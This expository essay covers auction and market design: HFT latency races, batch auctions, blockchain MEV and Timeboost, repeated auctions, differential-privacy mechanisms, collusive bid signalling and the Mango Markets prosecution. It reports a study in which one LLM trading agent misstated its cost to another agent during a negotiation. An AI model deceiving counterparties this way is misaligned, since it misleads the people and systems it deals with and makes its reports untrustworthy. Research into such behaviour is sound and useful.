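Ordinary market records can't show how common these races are, because they omit orders that had no effect, such as one that arrives a moment too late to hit a quote. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, therefore used the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, which includes its replies to traders who were too late. Their data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

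In the study, a race meant that at least two participants went for the same quote, some succeeded and some failed, and their messages came too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The longest gap that qualified averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in a typical share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds in an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day and accounted for 22 per cent of the day's trading volume.

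The average race was worth only about £2, and six firms won 82 per cent of races. Those six did most of the trading against out-of-date quotes, while other firms had posted 58 per cent of the quotes that were traded against.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races add roughly £50 to the cost of a £1 million trade, and that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They put the annual profits from the races at about £60 million in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The 17 per cent depends heavily on what counts as a race. In the 2021 working paper, the figure is 7 per cent with a window of 50 microseconds and 42 per cent with a window of 3 milliseconds. The worldwide figure is even less certain, because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and the same tests give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It also leaves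 out bonds, currencies and futures.

About a fifth of the races had lost money a second later, so some of the signals that set them off must have been misleading. According to the paper, the cost per trade is small enough that ordinary households needn't worry about it when they save for retirement.

### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose replacing the continuous market with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, for example a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at a single price that balances supply and demand. The exchange ignores the order of arrival within the interval, so it treats those messages as simultaneous, as the static model assumes.

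In the example, the jump will usually come early enough in the interval for the quoting firm to cancel. If the firm doesn't cancel in time, its nine rivals' orders all go into the same auction, so the rivals compete on price instead of speed. A bid of 101 loses to a bid of 105, which loses to one of 109. With nine buyers competing for one share, the price ends up close to 110, and the quoting firm gets about what its share is worth.

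A small lead in speed also becomes nearly worthless. A trader who hears news 100 microseconds before everyone else can use that lead only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which happens a thousandth of the time.

Batching delays both prices and trades. News waits half an interval on average, or a twentieth of a second, before the price reflects it, and so does an investor's order. A person wouldn't notice, but a firm that sells an option and buys the share to cover itself would, because the share price can move while its order waits. If one exchange switches to batches and others trading the same share stay continuous, its last price will also be slightly older than theirs for most of each interval. Longer intervals make speed less valuable but make all of these problems worse. The 17 per cent estimate includes the saving to investors and subtracts nothing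 for the delay.

Batch auctions also leave a strategist with room to plan. Honest bidding is not a dominant strategy in them, because a buyer who wants many shares can ask for fewer and so keep down the price of the shares it gets. The best number to ask for depends on the other orders, which the buyer must forecast. An exchange that held an auction every tenth of a second would hold 306,000 a day in each share, mostly among the same few firms, and repetition this frequent makes collusion easier.

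Some exchanges, including the London Metal Exchange and the Chicago Stock Exchange, have instead proposed speed bumps, which are short deliberate delays. Regulators had not broadly agreed on either remedy when Aquilina and colleagues wrote.

### When the operator chooses the order

A stock exchange orders messages by when they arrive, but on many blockchains whoever assembles the next block can read the waiting transactions and put them in any order. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from reordering transactions, inserting new ones or leaving some out. Philip Daian and colleagues first defined it formally in a 2020 paper.

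The sandwich trade is the best-known case. Suppose an exchange program holds 600 tokens and 600 dollars, and sets its prices so that the product of the two amounts stays at 360,000, ignoring fees. A buyer sends an order to spend $180, which would normally get her about 138 tokens. An attacker sees the pending order and arranges to trade just before and just after it.

| Step | Dollars held by the program | Tokens held by the program | Result |
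|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 600 | |
| Attacker spends $120 | 720 | 500 | attacker gets 100 tokens |
| Buyer spends $180 | 900 | 400 | buyer gets 100 tokens |
| Attacker sells 100 tokens | 720 | 500 | attacker gets $180 |

The attacker gains $60, and the buyer gets 38 fewer tokens than she would have. The program applied its formula correctly at every step. The buyer can protect herself by setting a minimum number of tokens she will accept, and the attacker can then take only the difference between that minimum and 138. If she sets the minimum too close to 138, an ordinary price movement will make her order fail.

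The attack works because someone sees the buyer's message before it takes effect, like the rival who reads a sealed bid. One remedy is to hide the message with threshold encryption, in which several parties each hold part of a key and combine the parts to read a transaction only after fixing the order. Other schemes make a group of computers agree on an order that reflects when each of them received the transactions. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) lists several such schemes and notes that they often add complexity, delay and communication, or need more than one party to do the ordering. Encryption also creates new opportunities for attack, including some attacks that recover keys by timing the software that uses them.

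Processing messages in random order rewards traders for sending copies, though it looks simpler. If two traders each send one order for the same out-of-date quote, each wins half the time. If one of them sends nine copies, it wins nine times in ten. The London exchange had a little of this randomness by accident. Its computers took slightly varying times to pass messages on, so the message that arrived first lost about 4 per cent of races. Aquilina and colleagues looked for firms that sent the same message through several accounts to exploit this, and found none, probably because the exchange knows its members and would easily have spotted them. On a blockchain, nine copies can come from nine addresses that nobody can link, so a blockchain that shuffled messages would have to charge for each copy, including those that fail.

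### Selling a head start

Arbitrum, a blockchain that processes transactions cheaply on its own and records the results on Ethereum, sells priority instead. A single operator, called the sequencer, processes transactions in the order they arrive, and outsiders can't see them while they wait. That leaves a race much like London's. When a token's price moves on a large conventional exchange, a program on Arbitrum still offers the old price. The program can't cancel its quote, because its price changes only when somebody trades with it, so it loses every race.

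Timeboost, which Arbitrum has used since 17 April 2025, delays ordinary transactions by 200 milliseconds and lets the winner of a sealed-bid second-price auction skip the delay for one minute. Each auction closes 15 seconds before the minute it covers, according to *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026).

A second-price auction is strategy-proof if each bidder knows its own value, but bidders for the lane don't know theirs. The lane is worth more when prices move more, so a bidder has to forecast the coming minute, and a better forecaster will win more of the valuable minutes. The values aren't private either, because the bidders are all trying to profit from the same price movements, like oil companies surveying the same field.

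Messias and Torres studied 494,608 of these auctions, up to April 2026. The trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute, together with Kairos, which resells access to the lane, won 99.74 per cent of them. The median auction had two bids. This concentration makes the price depend on very few bidders, though it isn't by itself a fault, because an auction is supposed to give the lane to whoever can make the most of it.

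In early 2026 Kairos began to offer a service designed for the kind of arbitrage that Selini and Wintermute do, charging by the transaction instead of by the minute. This suited the two firms, since auction winners had been using the lane in only about a tenth of the blocks in their minute. They moved much of their trading to Kairos and bid less often themselves. From mid-February, Kairos won about 91 per cent of the auctions. The average price of a minute, which had been roughly $10 to $30, fell to $5.65, and the price was often just a few dollars.

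Messias and Torres conclude that the design allows collusion. Their data don't show that any took place, and the price could have fallen this far without it. Two rivals became customers of a third company because that was cheaper, so the auction lost the bids that had set its price. Resale is another channel that was left out. Over the whole period, Arbitrum collected about $7.1 million, which by the paper's estimates is less than half of what the lane's users earned from arbitrage.

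Timeboost was also meant to reduce the speculative transactions that races produce. After the launch, the share of all Arbitrum transactions that failed fell from 13.8 to 12.6 per cent. In the fast lane, however, 30 per cent failed, and about 41 per cent of those sent by Kairos did. Messias and Torres traced some of these failures to Kairos sending several customer transactions that depend on one another without checking whether they conflict. Kairos earns nothing from the ones that fail. They warn that someone could use this to fill the top of a block with deliberate failures and delay everyone else.

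They suggest shorter rounds, a limit on how often one participant can win, or a random choice among the highest bidders. They acknowledge that a participant could use false names to get around a limit on wins. The random choice has the same weakness, because a company could take several of the top places under different names.

### What AI participants add

Large language models are much too slow to compete in these races themselves. A London race usually lasted millionths of a second, and a large model takes thousands of times longer to produce a single word. The winning trader will be a small, specialised program, but a more capable system can help build it, choose which signals it responds to and decide where to run it.

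Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues where American shares trade, and a price change on one sets off races on the rest. Ordinary software already competes in many of these races at once. A better planner could find pairs of assets that move together and that nobody else is watching, and it would have no rivals in the race until others noticed the link.

The evidence for this is thin. The London data are from 2015, before today's language models existed, and the Arbitrum records don't distinguish AI systems from simpler programs. Kairos bids using a model that predicts what the next minute will be worth, so forecasting already matters in that auction. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's judgements of news headlines helped to predict share prices the next day, but that is a much longer timescale than a race for quotes.

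A system that reads better than its rivals would have an advantage even in a market that had switched to batch auctions. Budish and colleagues' remedy deals with information that many participants see and understand at about the same time. Suppose a company publishes a 200-page report, and one system finds a serious problem on page 140 within two seconds, while its rivals need a minute. Although the report is public, the system can sell in hundreds of batch auctions at close to the old price, because no other informed seller is there to push the price down. If several systems read equally well, competition among them would make the price fall almost at once. Until then, quoting firms would widen their spreads to cover their losses to the better reader as well.

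## Information that leaks from one round to the next

A bidder's own bids also reveal information. The case for strategy-proof mechanisms depended on a sale happening once and affecting nothing afterwards. In a market that runs every week, the seller keeps the bids and learns from them.

Suppose a seller holds a weekly second-price auction and can set a reserve, or minimum price. Bidder D values the item at 10, and its only rival always bids 4. The seller starts with no reserve and then sets each week's reserve at 80 per cent of the previous week's highest bid. If D bids its true value, it pays 4 in the first week and 8 in every later week. If it bids 5, the reserve never rises above 4, and D pays 4 every week. Over ten weeks, D gains 24 by bidding its true value and 60 by bidding 5.

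Each auction is strategy-proof on its own, and D gains 6 in the first week with either bid. The low bid then saves D 4 in every following week. But if the rival bids 6 one week, D loses an item it could have bought for 6. How low D should bid therefore depends on a forecast of the rival's bids.

This matters most where few bidders compete. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, in a paper discussed below, note that many auctions on online advertising exchanges have only one bidder, so the reserve sets the price. They cite a 2007 study by Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky, which found that advertisers on search engines bid strategically and that this reduced the seller's revenue.

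### What a patient buyer costs the seller

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who offers the same buyer one item in each of T rounds. The seller announces in advance how she will set prices, and the buyer accepts or refuses each offer. Values and prices lie between 0 and 1.

Standard learning algorithms guarantee that the seller will earn nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned, given the buyer's answers. The guarantee is of little use here because the buyer can choose those answers to lower the price. A buyer with a value of 0.9 can refuse every price above 0.05, and the algorithm will settle below 0.05. This still satisfies the guarantee, because 0.05 was the best price given those refusals.

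Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. They call the shortfall strategic regret. It depends on the buyer's patience, which they measure by adding up the weights the buyer gives to its gains in each round:

T_γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T.

Whatever algorithm the seller uses, her regret against some buyer is at least T_γ/12, where T_γ is the sum of the buyer's discount factors over all rounds. If the buyer cares equally about 1,000 rounds, T_γ is 1,000 and the bound is about 83. If each round matters 1 per cent less to the buyer than the one before, T_γ is about 100 and the bound falls to about 8.

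The proof treats the whole series as one sale. A buyer can behave throughout the series as if its value were different, which is equivalent to misreporting it once. Against a patient buyer, the seller can therefore do no better than repeat a single sale in which she knows nothing. In a single sale, a seller who charges 0.5 loses 0.5 if the buyer's value is 1 and almost as much if it is just below 0.5. Choosing the price at random reduces the worst loss but can't eliminate it.

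The seller can still quickly learn how much the buyer is willing to pay if she draws every price at random, because the buyer then has no reason to lie. But if she later uses the buyer's answers to set prices, a patient buyer has a reason to lie in the earlier rounds.

With impatient buyers, the seller can do much better. In one of the paper's algorithms, she starts with a price of 1 and lowers it slightly after each refusal. The buyer accepts once waiting for the next cut would lose more than the cut would save, and keeps accepting from then on. Another algorithm tries each price many times before using the results, so a buyer who wants to mislead the seller must first give up many good purchases. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) reports later algorithms whose regret barely grows with the number of rounds when the buyer's value is fixed.

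Amin and colleagues think impatience is realistic in advertising, because an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release. This impatience comes from the goods, so AI bidders would have it too. A factory that buys electricity every day has no such reason to be impatient.

### When outsiders learn the value

Even a seller who promises to forget every bid can't stop other people from using the bids they have seen. Sellers seldom used sealed second-price auctions, despite their attractive theoretical properties. *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, 1990) attributes this partly to bidders' fear of cheating, but even more to their reluctance to reveal their true values.

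Suppose a builder can do a job for 70 and bids for it in an auction where the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, which is 100. If the builder bids 70, its subcontractors can see that it will make 30, and they may demand a third of that. If it bids 95, it still wins and is paid 100, but it appears to be making only 5. Bidding its true cost is a dominant strategy in the auction alone, but not when the later negotiation is included. The problem is smaller in an open ascending auction, because the winner never has to reveal its limit.

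### Limiting what one report can change

Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people's data in published statistics, offers a way to limit these effects. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, define it for a mechanism M that chooses its output partly at random. M is ε-differentially private if

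Pr[M(t) = s] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(t′) = s]

for every output s and every two lists of reports t and t′ that differ in only one participant's report. When ε is small, e^ε is about 1 + ε. With ε = 0.01, changing one report can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.01.

McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), showed that this also limits the gain from lying. Let t be the list in which a participant tells the truth, t′ the list in which it lies, and u(s) its payoff from output s, which must not be negative. Its expected payoff from lying is

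Σ Pr[M(t′) = s] × u(s) ≤ e^ε × Σ Pr[M(t) = s] × u(s).

The sum on the right is its expected payoff from telling the truth. A lie can therefore multiply that payoff by at most e^ε, a gain of about 1 per cent when ε is 0.01. The payoff u(s) can include later consequences, such as next week's reserve price or a subcontractor's demands, provided other people learn only the output.

Differential privacy can't cover the choice of a winner. If P's bid in the licence sale could change its chance of winning by only 1 per cent, the sale would be little better than a lottery. The method suits decisions that depend on many people's reports, such as the price of a good the seller can copy.

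### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar also introduced a general way to make such decisions, called the exponential mechanism. The designer gives every possible output a score, such as the revenue it would bring in, and picks output s with a probability proportional to

exp(ε × score(s) / 2d),

where d is the most that one report can change any score. Better outputs are more likely, and ε determines how much more.

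Suppose a seller offers software to 1,000 buyers. Of these, 500 value a copy at 1, another 300 value it at 0.5, and the other 200 value it at 0. Each buyer reports one of these values, and everyone who reports at least the price gets a copy and pays that price. If everyone reports honestly, a price of 1 brings in 500 and a price of 0.5 brings in 400. One report can change either figure by at most 1, so d = 1.

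With ε = 0.1, the odds in favour of the better price are e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, and the seller chooses it 99 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.01, the odds are only 1.65 to 1, and she chooses it 62 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.001, she chooses it barely more than half the time. In a larger market, with 10,000 buyers in the same proportions, she chooses the better price 99 per cent of the time even with ε = 0.01.

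### A thousand rounds and a hundred names

Privacy losses add up when the same participant returns. If a buyer takes part in 1,000 sales, each with ε = 0.01, the simplest rule, adding the losses, gives a total of 10. The guarantee then allows the buyer's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e¹⁰, about 22,000, which is too loose to be useful.

Adding is too pessimistic, because each round's random choice may reveal more or less than expected and these variations partly cancel out. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010 that the total over k rounds is at most

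ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

if the designer accepts a small probability δ on top of the e^ε limit. For 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, the first term is 1.66 and the second 0.10, for a total of about 1.8. Even this would allow a lie to multiply the buyer's payoff by nearly six. These figures are upper limits, and the true gain may be much smaller, but a worst-case designer can rely only on the limit.

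To keep the total at 0.1 over 1,000 rounds, the designer needs an ε of about 0.0006 in each round. In the software sale, she would then choose the better price 51 per cent of the time. She would need about 167,000 buyers to get back to 99 per cent.

Using multiple identities weakens the guarantee in the same way. Changing 100 reports multiplies ε by 100, so an owner with 100 identities faces an ε of 1 instead of 0.01 and may be able to multiply its payoff by 2.7 in a single sale. The same is true of 100 separate companies that coordinate their reports.

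### Gains too small to notice

Even when a mechanism limits the gain from a lie, lying can still be better than honesty. In the software sale with ε = 0.01, a buyer who values a copy at 1 gains 0.5 if the price is 0.5 and nothing if the price is 1. If she reports 0.5 instead of 1, the recorded revenue from the higher price falls to 499, and the chance of the lower price rises from 37.75 to 37.87 per cent. If a copy is worth $100 to her, the lie earns her about 6 cents on average. She gains on average from this lie whatever the other buyers report.

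A person might not bother to lie. But if all 500 of these buyers lie, the reports show nobody willing to pay 1, and the seller chooses the lower price 88 per cent of the time. Her average revenue drops from 462 to 352. Each buyer's influence is tiny, as the theory guarantees, but the effects add up because every lie makes the lower price more likely.

Whether AI systems would take such gains depends on how they look for them. A program that learned only from its own results would need well over 100,000 sales to notice the difference, because the random choice of price hides it. A program that read the published rules could work out the best report in a moment and use it in every sale. The language models that Hoshino and colleagues tested in matching markets missed much larger gains, but software built to maximise profit would have no reason to forgo the 6 cents.

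### Making honesty exactly best

Nissim and colleagues repaired this weakness by having the designer choose at random between two mechanisms, usually the exponential mechanism but occasionally one that punishes lies. Because the gain from a lie is small, a small chance of punishment outweighs it.

In the software sale, the seller can sometimes ignore the revenue figures and draw a price at random between 0 and 1. A buyer who values a copy at 1 but reports 0.5 misses out whenever the price falls between 0.5 and 1, an average loss of 0.125. With ε = 0.01, the lie gains her at most 0.000625, so honesty becomes a dominant strategy if the seller draws a random price in about one sale in 200.

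Ensuring honesty lowers the seller's revenue because the exponential mechanism sometimes picks the wrong price and because random prices bring in only 287.5 on average. The table shows the result for each ε, using the smallest chance of a random price that makes honesty a dominant strategy.

| ε | Better price chosen when the exponential mechanism runs | Sales that need a random price | Average revenue (500 at best) |
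|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51% | 0.05% | 451 |
| 0.01 | 62% | 0.5% | 461 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 5% | 489 |
| 1 | almost always | 33% | 429 |

With ε = 0.1, the whole arrangement costs the seller only about 2 per cent of her revenue, but it relies on her holding buyers to their reports. If a buyer who reported 0.5 could still buy at 0.8, the random price would not punish the buyer for lying. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) notes that Nissim and colleagues work in a slightly non-standard setting for this reason. The calculation also covers only a single sale. If a lie lowers later prices too, the punishment has to be larger.

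When the designer wants the outcome with the highest total value, she can charge payments instead of using a lottery. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) proves that suitable payments make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful while keeping it differentially private. As ε grows without limit, the mechanism approaches the VCG auction, which achieves the highest total value but guarantees no privacy.

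### Learning a reserve price from bidders who plan ahead

A seller in repeated sales needs a method that makes lies costly today and limits their effect on tomorrow's prices. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) gives such a method for a seller who has a new copy of a good every day. In the simplest case, one bidder arrives each day, and some bidders return.

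Suppose a seller sets each day's price at whatever would have earned the most from all earlier bids, and today's price is 0.5. A bidder with a value of 0.4 can bid zero, because it would have lost anyway, and a bidder with a value of 0.9 can bid 0.5 and still win. Neither bidder loses anything by lying, and both lies lower future prices, which may end up close to zero.

In one design, the seller sets the price at random on a small fraction of days, so a bid far from the bidder's true value risks a real loss. On the other days, she uses totals of past bids with random noise added. She keeps these noisy totals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more days and combines the blocks she needs. Over 1,000 days, each bid enters at most ten blocks, whereas an early bid would affect hundreds of totals if she recalculated one long total every day.

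Differential privacy alone would not be enough, because its usual guarantee treats the other bids as fixed, while in practice later bidders react. A low bid today changes tomorrow's price, which affects what the next bidder does and then the price after that. Huang and colleagues prove that their method has a slightly stronger property that limits the whole chain of reactions.

Bidders still don't bid exactly their values, but they bid close enough for the seller to set a price. Her shortfall over T days grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so her average loss per day shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Ignoring constants that the paper's summary doesn't give, she needs around 10,000 days to get the average loss down to a tenth of the highest possible value, and 100 million to get it down to a hundredth. An advertising exchange can hold that many sales, but a government selling telecoms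 licences can't.

The method must also assume either that bidders discount the future or that no bidder takes part in a large share of the sales. The result of Amin and colleagues implies that no method works without at least one of these assumptions. A patient bidder who returns every day under a new name breaks the second, and the seller may not notice. Bidders must also see only their own results. If the seller published every winning price, a bidder could respond to other people's sales, and the proof would no longer apply.

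With several bidders and several copies a day, the seller also has to hide each bidder's influence on the others' results that day. She uses a weaker form of privacy, in which a bidder's report may affect its own outcome but hardly affects what everyone else sees. This can cover the choice of winners, but only in very large markets. For the same loss of a tenth, and again leaving out constants, the stated condition allows fewer copies than bidders only when more than about a million bidders arrive each day.

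### What AI traders do with each other's values

These methods all work by keeping information from participants or blurring it. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how ten large language models trade when they know more or less about one another. They told every model to maximise its own gain. Each auction lasted one round, so the experiment shows how traders use what they have learned about others' values, but not how they would protect their own over time.

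Each of 30 auctions had three buyers and three sellers, all run by the same model. Every trader submitted one price without seeing the others' prices. The program matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next-highest with the next-lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. This rule is not strategy-proof, because a buyer can lower the price by bidding less. In one version the traders knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and in another they knew the exact figures.

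| Model | Gains achieved with rankings only | Gains achieved with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The percentages are shares of the highest total gain possible. Exact values reduced the total for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auctions still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but both sides demanded too much. If a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller can supply it for 40, both can gain from a trade. But when each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid 50 while the seller asks for 70, so they don't trade and neither gains.

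Erdogan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with four models in which only one side knew the exact values. With all four, sellers' share of the gains rose when only the sellers had the values and fell when only the buyers did. This is good evidence that Rothkopf and colleagues' worry applies to AI traders, since a side that learned the other's limits used them to take more. In single-item bargaining with one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 69 per cent of the gains when they knew only that a deal was possible, and 97 per cent when both sides knew the exact values.

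More information sometimes helped everyone. When two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total from 98 to 91 per cent but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86. With ten kinds of goods, where useful trades are harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with exact values. A seller who hides every figure may therefore prevent some useful trades.

Some agents also misled others about their values. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer accepted this in its written reasoning. The seller later refused 26, and the two missed a deal worth a combined 4.2. Erdogan and colleagues caution that a single conversation doesn't establish an intention to deceive.

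Each model saw each situation only once and ran with low reasoning effort, so the results don't show how much a model's choices vary or what it would do with more thought. The researchers also used artificial markets, chosen to make particular kinds of behaviour possible.

In another test, the researchers gave the exact values to a third copy of the model, which proposed an exchange that both agents could accept or refuse. With four models, this mediator came close to the highest possible total, although direct negotiation had gone worse with exact values than with rankings alone. A mediator therefore lets traders use precise information without showing it to each other. But it also receives everyone's limits, so the traders have to trust whoever runs it not to use or share them.

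## Gaps and ambiguities in the written rules

In mechanism design theory, the outcome function g assigns a result to every combination of messages. But the rules of a real sale are text or code written with particular situations in mind. Even a participant acting alone under one identity can profit from what those rules omit or leave unclear.

A *loophole* is a move that the rules allow but the designer did not foresee. An *ambiguous term* is one that two people can reasonably read in different ways. *Discretion* is the power to decide something later, such as whether to disqualify a bidder.

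Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, describes an expensive loophole in Turkey's 2000 sale of two telecoms licences. The government sold the licences one after the other and set the minimum price of the second at whatever the first had fetched. One firm bid far more for the first licence than it could be worth if another firm held the second. Nobody would pay that much for the second licence, so it went unsold and the firm had no competitor.

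In an Australian sale of satellite television licences, two bidders each made many sealed bids for the same licences and later defaulted on the bids they didn't like, because the government had set no penalty for defaulting. In such a sale, a bidder that offers 10, 8 and 6 when its best rival offers 5 can default on its two higher bids and buy for 6.

### Why no rulebook is complete

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what happens in every possible situation. The parties can't foresee every situation, and writing down all those they can foresee would be too expensive. If the right outcome depends on 20 yes-or-no circumstances, a full contract has to cover more than a million cases. Some circumstances also can't be proved in court, so including them in the contract would achieve little.

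Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals people give AI systems to incomplete contracts. They argue that people manage with such contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. A contract with a removal firm doesn't need to forbid driving over the customer's flowerbeds. An AI system that treated only the written text as binding would not be restrained by these unwritten terms.

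Rules written as a program can still leave gaps. The program determines what happens after a participant sends any message it accepts, but not what the participant has promised by sending the message or whether a court will let the participant keep the proceeds.

### Bids that carry messages

From August 1996 to January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 mobile-phone licences, three in each of 493 numbered local markets. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bid on any of them. Bidders could name any whole number of dollars above a minimum, and after each round the FCC published every bid and who had made it.

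The last three digits of a bid worth hundreds of thousands of dollars hardly affect its price, but they can identify a market. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) reconstructs how the telephone company US West used these digits against a smaller rival, McLeod. Both wanted a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod already held the high bids on two Iowa licences, $287,000 for Waterloo and $56,000 for Marshalltown.

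| Round | Bidder | Licence | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod | Rochester | $795,000 |
| 59 | US West | Rochester | $875,000 |
| 59 | US West | Waterloo | $313,378 |
| 60 | McLeod | Waterloo | $345,000 |
| 62 | McLeod | Rochester | $963,000 |
| 64 | US West | Rochester | $1,059,000 |
| 64 | US West | Marshalltown | $62,378 |
| 65 | McLeod | Marshalltown | $69,000 |

McLeod then stopped bidding for Rochester, after raising its bids in Iowa by $71,000 to recover licences it had thought were safe. US West paid nothing for its retaliatory bids because McLeod outbid it both times.

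Cramton and Schwartz found that six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, by code or by plain retaliation. These six won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the licences open to companies of every size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. The licences that bidders won by signalling were not noticeably cheap, perhaps because rivals fought hardest over them. A threat can also lower prices in markets where nobody has to carry it out. Cramton and Schwartz stress that the evidence is circumstantial, and they make no claim about what any bidder intended.

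In 1997 the FCC announced a $650,000 fine against Mercury PCS for using the final digits of its bids to give market numbers. In a later auction, the FCC had bidders choose from nine preset raises, the largest of which was 90 per cent, instead of typing in their own amounts.

This made code bidding harder, but bidders can still send a message through the menu. Three successive choices from nine options have 729 possible combinations, enough to number all 493 markets, although the rival would have to know the code. The digits may not have mattered much anyway, because a company that is suddenly outbid on a licence it has held for a hundred rounds can usually guess why. Cramton and Schwartz found that retaliation succeeded in 12 of 23 bouts with coded digits and in 7 of 14 without them.

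Bidders in Germany's 1999 spectrum sale could signal to each other without a code. The government offered ten blocks in a similar auction, and each new bid on a block had to beat the last by at least 10 per cent. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. The only other serious bidder, T-Mobil, bid less in that round.

Raising 18.18 million by 10 per cent gives almost exactly 20 million. If T-Mobil took blocks 1 to 5 at that price and left the others alone, each company would get half the spectrum at the same price. T-Mobil did so, and the auction closed after two rounds. According to Klemperer, one of its managers later said there had been no agreement, but that T-Mobil had "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer".

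Mannesmann had used the rule about raises, a routine way to keep an auction moving, to make its offer. Preset raises like the FCC's would not have prevented this, since Mannesmann could have proposed the same division by bidding one step higher on half the blocks.

Both sales differed from the sealed-bid auctions in which honesty is a dominant strategy. All the bids were within the message space, but rivals could see them and respond, so a bid also worked as a proposal or a threat.

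### What "borrow" meant on Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service that ran as a program on a blockchain. Users could borrow against assets they held there, and the program used market prices to value those assets.

Suppose a program lends up to 80 per cent of the value of a user's assets. A trader with 100 tokens priced at $1 can borrow $80. If the trader's own purchases push the price up to $10, the program will lend $800. The trader can keep the money and leave the lenders with the tokens, which soon fall back to $1.

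In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to raise the price of MNGO, the token of the Mango Markets exchange, then used contracts tied to that price to borrow about $110 million. He called it a legal trading strategy. Supporters of this view say that "code is law", meaning that people may do anything the software allows.

A jury rejected that defence in April 2024 and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, which is fraud by electronic communication. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. According to Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025), in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, he threw out the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them. That part of the ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the conduct was lawful.

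The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no evidence of a false statement. Prosecutors had argued that pressing the "borrow" button implied that the collateral was sound and that the loan would be repaid. The judge replied that the program itself had measured the collateral, and that Mango had no terms of service to give the button that meaning. On the evidence, the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral".

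Prosecutors read the same word differently in their appeal brief of 22 December 2025. They argue that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They add that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compare the program with banks' loan-approval software, which people can still defraud. The appeals court had not ruled when DL News reported on the brief in early 2026.

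Even if the acquittal stands, it protects exploiters less than "code is law" suggests. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge gave Mango's software no weight when he considered trades on other platforms, and assessed those trades by their effect on the wider market. A participant that follows one program's rules exactly may therefore still be breaking the law on another platform.

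Lawyers are already testing how far the ruling reaches. Two brothers, James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, stood trial over a $25 million scheme that exploited crypto trading programs, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a later hearing at which James's lawyer asked for an acquittal, arguing that James, like Eisenberg, had only used a design flaw.

### When the operator or regulator can choose

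Someone with discretion can step in when the rules have loopholes or are ambiguous, but participants can predict how that person will use that discretion.

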